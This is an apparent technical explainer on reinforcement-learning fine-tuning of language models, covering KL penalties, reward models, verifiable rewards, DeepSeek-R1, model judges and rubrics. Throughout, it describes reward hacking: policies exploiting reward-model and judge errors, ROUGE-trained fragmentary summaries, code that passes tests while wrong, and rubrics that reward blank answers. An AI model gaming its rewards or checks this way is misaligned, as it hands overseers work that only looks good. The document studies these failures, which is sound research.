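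*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from a check of correctness. When a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the optimum multiplies the odds of being correct by $\exp(1/\beta)$. A model that starts out right 1% of the time would be right 2.7% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the probability of a correct answer would rise from one in a million to 99.8%. But the formula gives only the result of perfect optimisation, and a training run that samples a few thousand rollouts for such a prompt would almost certainly never produce a correct answer to reward.

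### How far best-of-n moves

Best-of-n also changes the distribution of answers, so its KL divergence from the reference model is a useful yardstick. Many papers calculate this divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The formula is nearly exact when $n$ is modest and each answer is so unlikely that the samples almost always differ, which is often true of long texts.

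The limit is 0.64 nats at $n = 4$ and less than 6 nats even at $n = 1{,}000$. In the example above, best-of-4 chooses A only if all four samples are A, which has probability $0.70^4$, or 0.24. It chooses C if at least one sample is C, which has probability $1 - 0.95^4$, or 0.19. It chooses B with the remaining probability, 0.57. The mean reward is 0.95 and the KL divergence is 0.46 nats. The exponential formula gives a mean reward of 0.99 at the same divergence, so the mean reward of best-of-4 is close to the highest possible at that divergence.

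Unlike penalised reinforcement learning, best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so raising C's reward from 2 to 200 would change nothing. It cannot make any answer more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the starting model. Beirami and colleagues also cite several experiments in which best-of-n achieved better win rates than penalised reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence.

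### Estimating the divergence from samples

Training programs estimate the KL divergence, like the gradient, from sampled rollouts. The simplest estimator, K1, is the log-ratio of the two probabilities for each sampled token. K3 is a common alternative. If $u$ is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy, then

$$\text{K1} = -\log u, \qquad \text{K3} = u - 1 - \log u$$

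K1 and K3 both equal the true divergence on average. For example, if a vocabulary has two tokens, and the policy gives each 50% while the reference model gives them 40% and 60%, the true divergence is 0.020 nats. K1 is +0.223 for the first token and −0.182 for the second, while K3 is 0.023 and 0.018. K3 is never negative and is usually much less noisy than K1.

The penalty can be applied through the reward or directly in the loss. Early work on human preferences subtracted an estimate of the divergence from the starting model from the reward, so it affected the model through the advantages. GRPO adds the estimate to the loss as a separate term and differentiates it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that an estimator with the right average can still give a gradient with the wrong average. Changing the weights changes both the log-ratio of each answer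 and how often the model writes that answer, and the true gradient of the divergence includes both effects. Subtracting the estimate from the reward captures only the change in frequency, while differentiating it in the loss captures only the change in the estimate itself.

For K1, the part of the gradient that the loss captures averages to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does not bias REINFORCE. K1 is therefore correct when placed in the reward but adds only noise, and no penalty, when placed in the loss. K3 gives a wrong gradient in either place. The table shows the gradients for the two-token vocabulary, with a single weight that makes the first token more likely. The reference model gives that token a probability of 40%, and a positive number means that the penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference. The last column gives the results from Shah and colleagues,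 who trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

| Penalty | Gradient when the policy gives 50% | Gradient when the policy gives 90% | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True KL gradient | 0.101 | 0.234 | |
| K1 in the reward | 0.101 | 0.234 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | 0.001 | −0.266 | Partial or complete collapse |
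| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.500 | Stable |

Using K3 in the reward can increase the drift from the reference model that it is meant to reduce. At 90%, the policy rarely writes the second token, although the reference model gives that token the higher probability. K3 therefore assigns it a very large penalty, and training makes it even rarer. Using K3 in the loss always pushes the policy toward the reference model, but with the wrong strength once the policy has moved far.

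Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's relative gain was 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of its training. The eight-billion-parameter Llama model gained more on mathematics (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%). Shah and colleagues could not fully explain the advantage. Part of it may come from strength, since K3 in the loss can be a stronger penalty at the same $\beta$, and weaker penalties scored better throughout their experiments. But a further test supports their account of the gradients, because putting K3 in both the reward and the loss, which restores the correct gradient, also beat K3 in the loss alone.

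### Choosing β, including zero

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences from the starting model. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ automatically during training, raising it by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. In one experiment the target was 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens. A higher target gave higher rewards but less natural text.

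For tasks with checkable answers, many recent developers set $\beta$ to zero. Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, trace the change to DAPO, the GRPO variant from 2025, whose developers argued that the penalty held models back. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. Shah and colleagues' experiments mostly support dropping the penalty when the model trains on fresh samples. Lower values of $\beta$ gave higher scores in mathematics, and having no penalty worked best in a test on predicting the inputs and outputs of programs. Mittal and colleagues also got better and more stable mathematics results as they lowered $\beta$. Although the penalty lowers accuracy, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found in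 theory and in small path-finding experiments that it preserves variety.

Setting $\beta$ to zero is riskier with a learned reward. A reward model usually learns from comparisons between texts that the starting model wrote, so its scores are most reliable for similar texts. As the policy moves away from the starting model, the reward model has to score text unlike its training data, and the policy can drift towards text that the reward model overrates. One remedy is to collect new human comparisons during training and update the reward model. When Ziegler and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting summaries 71% of the time over those from a policy whose reward model was trained only on the original model's text. The extra comparisons made no clear difference on simpler style tasks.

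A program that compares a final number with the correct one works equally well however far the policy has moved from the starting model. But without a penalty, the objective gives the policy no reason to preserve what the program doesn't check, such as readable reasoning or the ability to do other tasks. Every policy that always gets the right answer earns the same reward, including one that writes the same strange solution to a problem every time. If the checker is faulty, the policy can also learn to exploit its errors, as it can with a learned reward. Mittal and colleagues note that several large training recipes still include the penalty, although it is now mainly used in tasks without checkable answers.

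The penalty can also help in large runs where an older version of the model writes the rollouts. Shah and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on number puzzles with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training became unstable without a penalty, but a coefficient of only 0.005 kept it stable, whether the penalty was K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

### Constraints that adapt to the text

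A fixed penalty discourages useful and harmful changes alike. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) proposes weighting the penalty on each token by how certain the original model was there. The policy is then free to explore where the original model was unsure, but still incurs nearly the full penalty for changing text the original model was confident about. This worked better than the ordinary penalty on addition problems, which are a narrow test.

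Ma and colleagues replace the KL penalty with corrections from the reference model. After the policy writes an answer, the reference model is given the prompt and the answer, with instructions to copy whatever is correct and change as little as possible. If the correction earns a higher reward than the original answer, they add a supervised loss that trains the policy to write it. When the answer is already good, the reference model has nothing to correct, so nothing constrains the policy. Each correction starts from the policy's latest answer, so the target moves with the policy.

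They compared this method with a fixed KL penalty and with no constraint, using PPO to train a three-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue and on programming. With the fixed penalty, the KL divergence and the reward both levelled off. Without a constraint, the reward rose and then collapsed. With the corrections, the reward kept rising while the model moved steadily further from its starting point. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model whose average pass@1 on four benchmarks started at 25.2%. DAPO raised it to 29.3%, and DAPO with corrections raised it to 33.0% but took 48% more training time.

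Two features of these experiments make it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from a better constraint. In the PPO comparison, the researchers raised the learning rate until training with the fixed penalty began to collapse, then tuned the penalty to restore stability. This suits a study of what happens far from the starting model, but gentler training might show a smaller difference. In the programming test, the reference model also received the reward for each answer and tried to repair the faulty programs, so the policy learned from worked corrections that ordinary DAPO does not provide. As the policy improved, the share of rollouts that yielded a better version fell below 10%.

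## Rewards from text metrics and human preferences

The reward sets the direction in which training moves the model, within the limit set by the penalty. For tasks such as summarising an article or answering an open question, no program can simply check whether an answer is right. Researchers first used scores that count the words a generated text shares with a human-written one as the reward. Later they trained models to predict which of two texts people would prefer.

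### Counting shared words

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, calculates the share $p_n$ of the generated word sequences that occur in the reference, for each length $n$ from one to four words. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP, which falls below 1 when the generated text is shorter than the reference:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

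Without the brevity penalty, a model could get a perfect score by writing only a short phrase that was sure to match.

Suppose the reference is "The bridge opened in March 1932". The sentence "The bridge opened in March 1923" has the wrong year, but it matches five of six single words, four of five pairs, three of four triples and two of three four-word sequences, so its BLEU score is 0.76. "The crossing was inaugurated in March 1932" is correct but shares no four-word sequence with the reference, so its score is 0. (Many programs replace such zeros with small values.)

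*ROUGE* (2004) introduced similar measures for summaries. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. *CIDEr* (2014) introduced a metric that scores an image caption by comparing it with several human ones. It gives more weight to rare word sequences, because phrases common across captions reveal little about a particular image. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015), which describes a public caption benchmark, adopted a version of CIDEr with added clipping and a length penalty to make it harder to game.

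All of these metrics can serve as rewards for REINFORCE, although none has a gradient. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, tried this on about 287,000 news articles with short human-written summaries. After supervised training, they continued with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article the model wrote one summary by sampling and another by greedy decoding, and the greedy summary's score served as the baseline. They trained another version on a weighted sum of the reinforcement learning loss and the supervised loss:

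$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma) L_{\text{SFT}}$$

They set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, partly to correct for the different sizes of the two losses. Human raters then scored summaries of 100 test articles from 1 to 10, with five raters per summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
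| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the least readable summaries. Its sentences often broke off towards the end. One summary of a motor-racing report included the fragments "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and scored 50 on ROUGE-1, against 42 for the supervised model's summary and 44 for the mixed model's. ROUGE gives credit for matching words even when the sentence is incomplete. Adding the supervised loss fixed this because it favours the words a human summary would be likely to have next. It works somewhat like the later KL penalty, but it pulls the model towards the human summaries instead of its own starting point. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) used the same mixture for the same reason.

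Text metrics also become less informative as models improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with human judges on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from supervised models. For summaries from models they trained on human preferences, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

### Turning choices into scores

To build a reward from preferences, researchers sample two or more answers to the same prompt and ask people which is better. A choice doesn't require the raters to agree on what a mark of 6 or 7 means. But reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer, and the usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their scores:

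$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the gap is 1 and the probability of preferring A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. Scores of 103 and 102 give the same probability. Gaps add up, so if B also beats C by 1, the gap between A and C is 2, and the predicted probability that people prefer A to C is 88%.

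The scores come from a reward model. Developers usually make it from a copy of the fine-tuned language model by replacing the layer that scores possible next tokens with one that outputs a single number for the whole answer. If $y_w$ is the answer a person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected, the training loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all comparisons. This is the negative log-probability of the choice that the person made. The last column of the table shows how strongly each comparison pushes the two scores apart, which is one minus the predicted probability.

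| Score of chosen answer minus score of rejected answer | Predicted probability of the choice | Loss | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.12 |

If people choose A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the opposing training updates balance when A's score is about 1 higher than B's, so the reward model learns how often people prefer an answer as well as which one they prefer.

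Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, collected comparisons faster by asking people to rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, because each answer appeared in many closely related comparisons. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together stopped the overfitting.

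During reinforcement learning, the reward is the reward model's score for a finished rollout minus the KL penalty. The reward model's loss compares only answers to the same prompt, so the scores for one prompt could all be 5 points higher than those for another without any difference in quality. This offset does not change the best policy, because adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies the numerator and $Z$ in the formula for $p^*$ by the same factor. But it can make the gradient noisier unless the baseline adapts to the prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

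### Summaries and instructions

Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, including summaries from the current policy, the starting model and the original posters. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it, with PPO and a KL penalty, to train a policy that outperformed a much larger supervised model. Its summaries were better than those of supervised models in accuracy, coherence and especially coverage of the post's main points. Longer summaries explained about a third of the 6.7-billion-parameter model's advantage over supervised training.

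The improvement also carried over to news articles. The 6.7-billion-parameter model had no training on news summaries, but people rated its summaries almost as highly as those of a model of the same size that had been fine-tuned on such summaries. Its summaries were about half as long as the fine-tuned model's.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT models by extending the method from one task to general instructions, most of them from users of OpenAI's models. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers for SFT and ranked model outputs for the reward model. The training sets had about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, which needed no human answers.

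People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. GPT-3 had only been pre-trained, so this comparison combines the effects of SFT and reinforcement learning. At 175 billion parameters, InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons with GPT-3, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. It also won 73% against a model of the same size trained only with SFT. This last comparison is the best measure of what reinforcement learning added, although the reward model also added a large amount of human judgement. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

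### Why a model can surpass its demonstrators

A model that imitates its examples perfectly produces the same mix of good and bad answers, so one of its answers has an even chance of being better than a randomly chosen example. If a reliable judge picks the best of four answers from the model, that answer beats the example 80% of the time, because each of the five texts is equally likely to be the best and four of them are the model's. The selected answer is better than the typical example, although the model has not become a better writer. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights so that it writes such answers at the first attempt.

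A judge can pick the better answer without being able to write it. For example, a reader who couldn't quickly write a good summary can still notice that one leaves out the main point. Choosing between two drafts also usually takes less time and skill than writing either. Stiennon and colleagues therefore expected preference training to be most useful where good demonstrations take great skill or a lot of time to write.

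The argument fails where judging is as hard as writing. A person who can't follow a proof or check a technical claim may choose the more confident answer over the correct one. The summary experiment does not show whether comparisons are a better use of money than demonstrations. Labellers spent thousands of hours on comparisons, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford an equal quantity of high-quality example summaries to test against them.

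### Disagreement, length and ageing data

Raters often disagree. The contractors who worked for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons. If two independent raters agree that often, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match an individual rater at most about 84% of the time. The reward models matched 72% of choices by the raters they had learned from and 70% of choices by other raters. The small difference suggests that the models had learned more than the tastes of particular people, but all the raters came from the same pool of contractors.

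A single score also hides why raters disagree. If half of them strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the reward model learns a gap of zero, just as it would if nobody cared. When most raters prefer one answer, reinforcement learning can exaggerate the majority. Suppose 73% of raters prefer A to B, which gives a reward gap of 1, and the reference model writes the two equally often. By the formula for $p^*$, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ writes A in 73% of the cases where it writes either. At $\beta = 0.1$ it writes A in more than 99.99% of them, so it almost never writes the answer that 27% of raters preferred.

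Raters may also judge something other than what the researchers wanted. In earlier work on summaries by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers favoured summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the researchers thought the resulting summaries were fairly poor. To address this, Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room for questions. These labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

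Length is the best-documented bias in reward models. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited versions. It preferred them 83% of the time, and a separate group of human raters did so 84% of the time. When the edits made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for people. The same model was good at detecting some errors of meaning, choosing the original summary 97% of the time over one that swapped the roles of the people involved.

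Preference data also becomes less useful as the policy's outputs move away from the texts that people compared. On pairs of summaries from the trained policies, the reward models of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with people 62% of the time. They did so much more often than ROUGE did, but they still made many errors that further training could exploit. Both research groups therefore collected some comparisons from newer policies, although Ouyang and colleagues still took most of theirs from supervised models. If training against a fixed reward model continues too long, the score keeps rising while the text gets worse, which is called over-optimisation.

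### Overlap scores and human ratings in recent work

Text metrics remain useful even though rewards can now be learned from human preferences. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU with reward models on nearly 900 prompts for which users of a public chatbot site had chosen between two answers. BLEU, calculated against five reference answers written by other language models, agreed with 74.2% of the choices. Two strong reward models agreed with roughly 76% to 78%, and a rule that always picked the longer answer agreed with 65.1%. BLEU needed good references, and its agreement dropped to 60.9%, below the length rule, when it had a single reference from a very small model. It also matched reward models poorly in mathematics, where the same correct result can take many forms.

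They then used GRPO to train three models on 5,000 prompts, with either BLEU or a reward model as the reward, and compared the results with SFT on the same prompts. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, with a language model as the judge.

| Model | Start | SFT | BLEU reward | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 34.3 | 40.0 | 44.6 | 45.9 |
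| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 30.1 | 32.2 | 33.8 | 36.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.2 | 31.6 |

Training with BLEU as the reward came close to training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model and did slightly better on Llama, where SFT did best. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which training method had produced which answer. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so they are weak evidence that the two methods were equally good.

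Chang and colleagues attribute the contrast with earlier failures to stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. A model that already writes fluently is less likely to produce the broken sentences that ROUGE training encouraged in 2017. The BLEU reward also depended indirectly on human preferences, because about half the training references came from models such as ChatGPT that had learned from preference data. Both rewards produced verbal habits. After BLEU training, the smaller Qwen model began 52% of its answers with "Certainly!", although fewer than 1% of the references contained the word. After training with the reward model, it began 71% with "Sure!".

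Other researchers train reward models on ratings of separate qualities instead of choices between whole answers. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to comment on stories rather than write them. They built three reward models from 1,920 pieces of feedback with human ratings. The first predicted whether the feedback addressed the story's biggest problem (priority), the second whether it was specific to the story, and the third whether following it would improve the story (actionability). Their predictions correlated with human ratings at 0.54, 0.87 and 0.65, in that order. The researchers then used GRPO to train the policy on either the average of the three scores or one score alone.

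Five people with experience in writing or editing rated 600 pieces of feedback from 1 to 5. The starting model, Gemma 2 with nine billion parameters, averaged 3.55 for overall constructiveness. The average was 3.69 after training on all three scores and 4.01 after training on actionability alone. The raters agreed only modestly with each other (0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), as might be expected when judging creative writing.

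The policy trained on all three rewards scored higher on the priority reward model than the policy trained on actionability alone, but people rated it lower for priority (4.24 against 4.45). The priority model was the least accurate of the three reward models, so the policy may have learned some of its errors.

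## Rewards from answer checkers, model judges and rubrics

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the answer. Training with a verifier is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### Matching answers, running tests and checking format

The simplest verifier compares a final answer with a known one. In Lambert's example, the model must find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. It learns to put its final answer in a box, a notation from mathematical typesetting, so that a short program can find it anywhere in the text. The reward is 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 otherwise. The program ignores the reasoning, so a solution with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound one. The program may also reject a correct answer in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 instead of 1/2, unless it can recognise equivalent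 expressions.

For programming tasks, the verifier runs the model's code on test inputs. Lambert's example is a function that returns the $n$th Fibonacci number, tested at $n$ = 0, 1 and 10, where the right values are 0, 1 and 55. Many programs can pass, so the developers don't need a reference solution. The reward can be the share of tests passed, or it can be all-or-nothing. A function that returns its input is right at 0 and 1 but wrong at 10, so it earns two thirds with partial credit and nothing without it. A function that returns 0 at 0, 1 at 1 and 55 for every larger input passes all three tests, although it is wrong for almost every input.

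Good tests therefore take some work to create. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used about 7,700 problems from programming contests that had not published their tests. They had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, used correct submissions to weed out invalid tests, and kept the tests that caught faulty submissions.

Many developers also reward the format of an answer, such as whether the reasoning and the final answer appear between the right markers. They can add this reward to the one for correctness or use it as a gate, so that any answer in the wrong format gets 0. The choice matters most early in training. Suppose a model writes four wrong answers, two of them in the right format. If the rewards are added, GRPO gives the well-formatted answers an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the model learns the format before it can solve the problem. With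 a gate, all four answers get 0 and the model learns nothing from them.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's R1 model helped make checkable rewards standard. In January 2025, Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published their method, including an experiment called R1-Zero that used no supervised fine-tuning. They used GRPO to train a base model with 671 billion parameters on problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the reward was the sum of a correctness score and a format score, weighted equally. Individual reasoning steps earned no reward. The team avoided learned reward models because they had seen policies exploit them in large runs and because retraining them takes a lot of compute.

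R1-Zero's pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had made from the same base model with more conventional fine-tuning, scored 39.2%. The base model's training data ran to July 2024, after the competition, so the data may include some of its problems despite filtering. But R1-Zero scored 88.1% on a Chinese olympiad held after the cut-off, compared with 43.2% for DeepSeek-V3.

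The model's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as the model went back over its work more often. Nobody had directly rewarded length or self-correction, but longer solutions with more checking were more often correct.

R1-Zero's text was hard to read, and the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one solution. Neither fault affected the reward, which depended only on the answer and the markers. R1-Zero was also weak at ordinary writing and open questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to general requests with those of another model, its win rate was 24.7%, while DeepSeek-V3's was 70.0%.

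To fix these problems, Guo and colleagues trained a new model, R1, in several stages. They first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable solutions, mostly rewritten versions of R1-Zero's correct answers. In the reinforcement learning that followed, they added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. In a separate test on a smaller model, this reward prevented language mixing, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered programming scores. They then used the resulting R1 model to write about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model again on all of these. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checkable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

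| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Following format instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 24.7% | 46.6% |
| R1 after first fine-tuning | 59.0% | 50.1% | 71.7% |
| After first reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 55.8% | 72.0% |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 62.1% | 78.1% |
| Final R1 | 79.8% | 87.6% | 83.3% |

In the first round of reinforcement learning, checkable rewards raised the mathematics score by 15 points but barely changed the score for general answers. The general score rose most in the last stage, which added reward models. The helpfulness model was trained on DeepSeek-V3's preferences, and another language model judged the benchmark, so the increase shows that training on one model's preferences raised another model's ratings. It is weaker evidence that people would like the answers more. Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only for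 the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training led the policy to exploit them.

### What developers do now

Few developers copied R1-Zero exactly. Lambert lists reasoning models that more than a dozen organisations released in 2025, and the usual recipe was closer to R1's. Developers usually fine-tuned a model on long worked solutions, then used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and still trained on human preferences. However, Mistral trained Magistral with reinforcement learning alone, and K2-V2 had only supervised fine-tuning after pre-training. Developers commonly added format rewards and filtered out problems that were too easy or too hard. By late 2025, they were also using checkable rewards to train agents that write and run software.

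Recent training recipes often reward more than correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cites reports from Microsoft and Xiaomi when discussing rewards for style, consistency and length. Developers also mix checkable rewards with graded ones for open questions. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) says one research group found that this mixture worked better than either kind alone.

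### Language models as judges

No program can check whether a story is moving or an explanation is clear, so developers often use a model judge, a language model that evaluates a text according to written instructions. Unlike an ordinary reward model, a judge doesn't need training on comparisons, and developers can change its standards by editing the instructions. It can also write out its reasons before giving a verdict.

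A judge that scores one text at a time might give each answer a mark from 1 to 10, which the training program rescales to between 0 and 1. The marks are noisy. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026), a strong model graded the same story repeatedly on a scale of 0 to 100, and its marks had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. Averaging several gradings reduces the noise but requires several times as many calls to the judge.

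A judge can also compare two texts, so it doesn't need a consistent scale. However, language models often favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so developers present each pair in both orders or randomise the order. To turn comparisons into rewards, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, picked one answer from each group at random as a reference and gave each of the others +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not. This takes little compute, but it discards information. In a group of eight, the reference has a one in four chance of being the best or worst answer, in which case the other seven all get the same reward, however much they differ.

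### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the judge's overall impression with a list of criteria for a particular prompt. Each criterion $j$ has a weight $w_j$, and the judge decides whether the answer meets it ($c_j = 1$) or not ($c_j = 0$). The reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight:

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

A check of one final answer is the special case with a single criterion.

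*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example, which asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives a total deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The table uses three of the rubric's seven criteria. Answer A calculates 780 mEq and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but doesn't show the formula.

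| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to give only part of the dose at first | 4 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 5/14 = 0.36 | 9/14 = 0.64 |

Answer A is dangerous but still earns about a third of the full reward, because an answer with a serious mistake loses only the weight of the criteria it fails. Rubrics can include negative weights for this reason. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an answer that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of its negative weight. If the example had a fourth criterion with weight −5 for recommending the full dose at once, Answer A would earn 5/19, or 0.26, and Answer B 14/19, or 0.74. But a blank page would also earn 0.26, because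 it avoids the fault. Rubric writers therefore need to choose carefully how much weight to give what an answer includes relative to what it avoids.

Gunjal and colleagues used language models to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, mostly with a reference answer as a guide. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO. In one comparison, they tested the trained models on 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with rubrics written by doctors. The model scored 23.9% when its reward was a single mark from a judge, 31.7% when the judge also saw a reference answer, and 35.9% when the judge used a rubric based on the reference answer. Rubrics written by people did about as well, at 34.8%. Using the same general criteria for every prompt worked less well than separate rubrics because the general criteria missed what each question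 required.

The best results came from having the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall mark from 1 to 10, rather than from using the formula. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional slightly raised the score, from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the weights seem to have mattered little. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini judged answers during both training and testing, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge. On a multiple-choice science test, which avoids this problem, the rubric-trained model's relative gain over training on single marks given without a rubric was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

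A rubric's usefulness also depends on how accurately the judge applies it. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on medical and science answers. GPT-4o-mini wrongly marked criteria as met in 10% of its judgements in medicine and 20% in science. The larger open model GPT-OSS-120B did so in about 5% of cases in each field but cost much more to run. With 16 rollouts per prompt and 7.5 criteria per rubric, the averages in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, checking each criterion separately would take 120 judgements per prompt. This makes cheaper judges attractive, but a policy can learn to exploit their errors.

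### Training a model to write stories

Ye and Benton studied how to train a model when good judgement is scarce. They had Qwen3-8B write short stories of about 1,000 words on suggested topics, with 500 prompts for training and 150 for testing. A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for a human expert. It wrote a detailed critique of each story, then scored the story from 0 to 100. Its instructions called for coherence and technical skill, discouraged clichés, overwrought prose and explicit philosophising, and left the choice of theme open.

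They first measured how much could be gained with unlimited expert judgement. Training directly on Opus's scores raised the average by 39 points but took more than 100,000 graded stories, far more than a human expert could read. Longer training made the stories collapse into a narrow pattern, so the researchers stopped it by hand. They then measured cheaper methods by the share of this gain that each one recovered:

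$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with expert rewards} - \text{starting score}}$$

The cheapest method used Qwen3-8B itself as the judge, with the same grading instructions as Opus. It recovered 8% of the gain, or about 3 points. This figure is generous, because Ye and Benton used Opus to find when the stories began to get worse and counted the best version before then. Qwen's judgements agreed somewhat with Opus's at first, but less so as the policy adapted to Qwen's.

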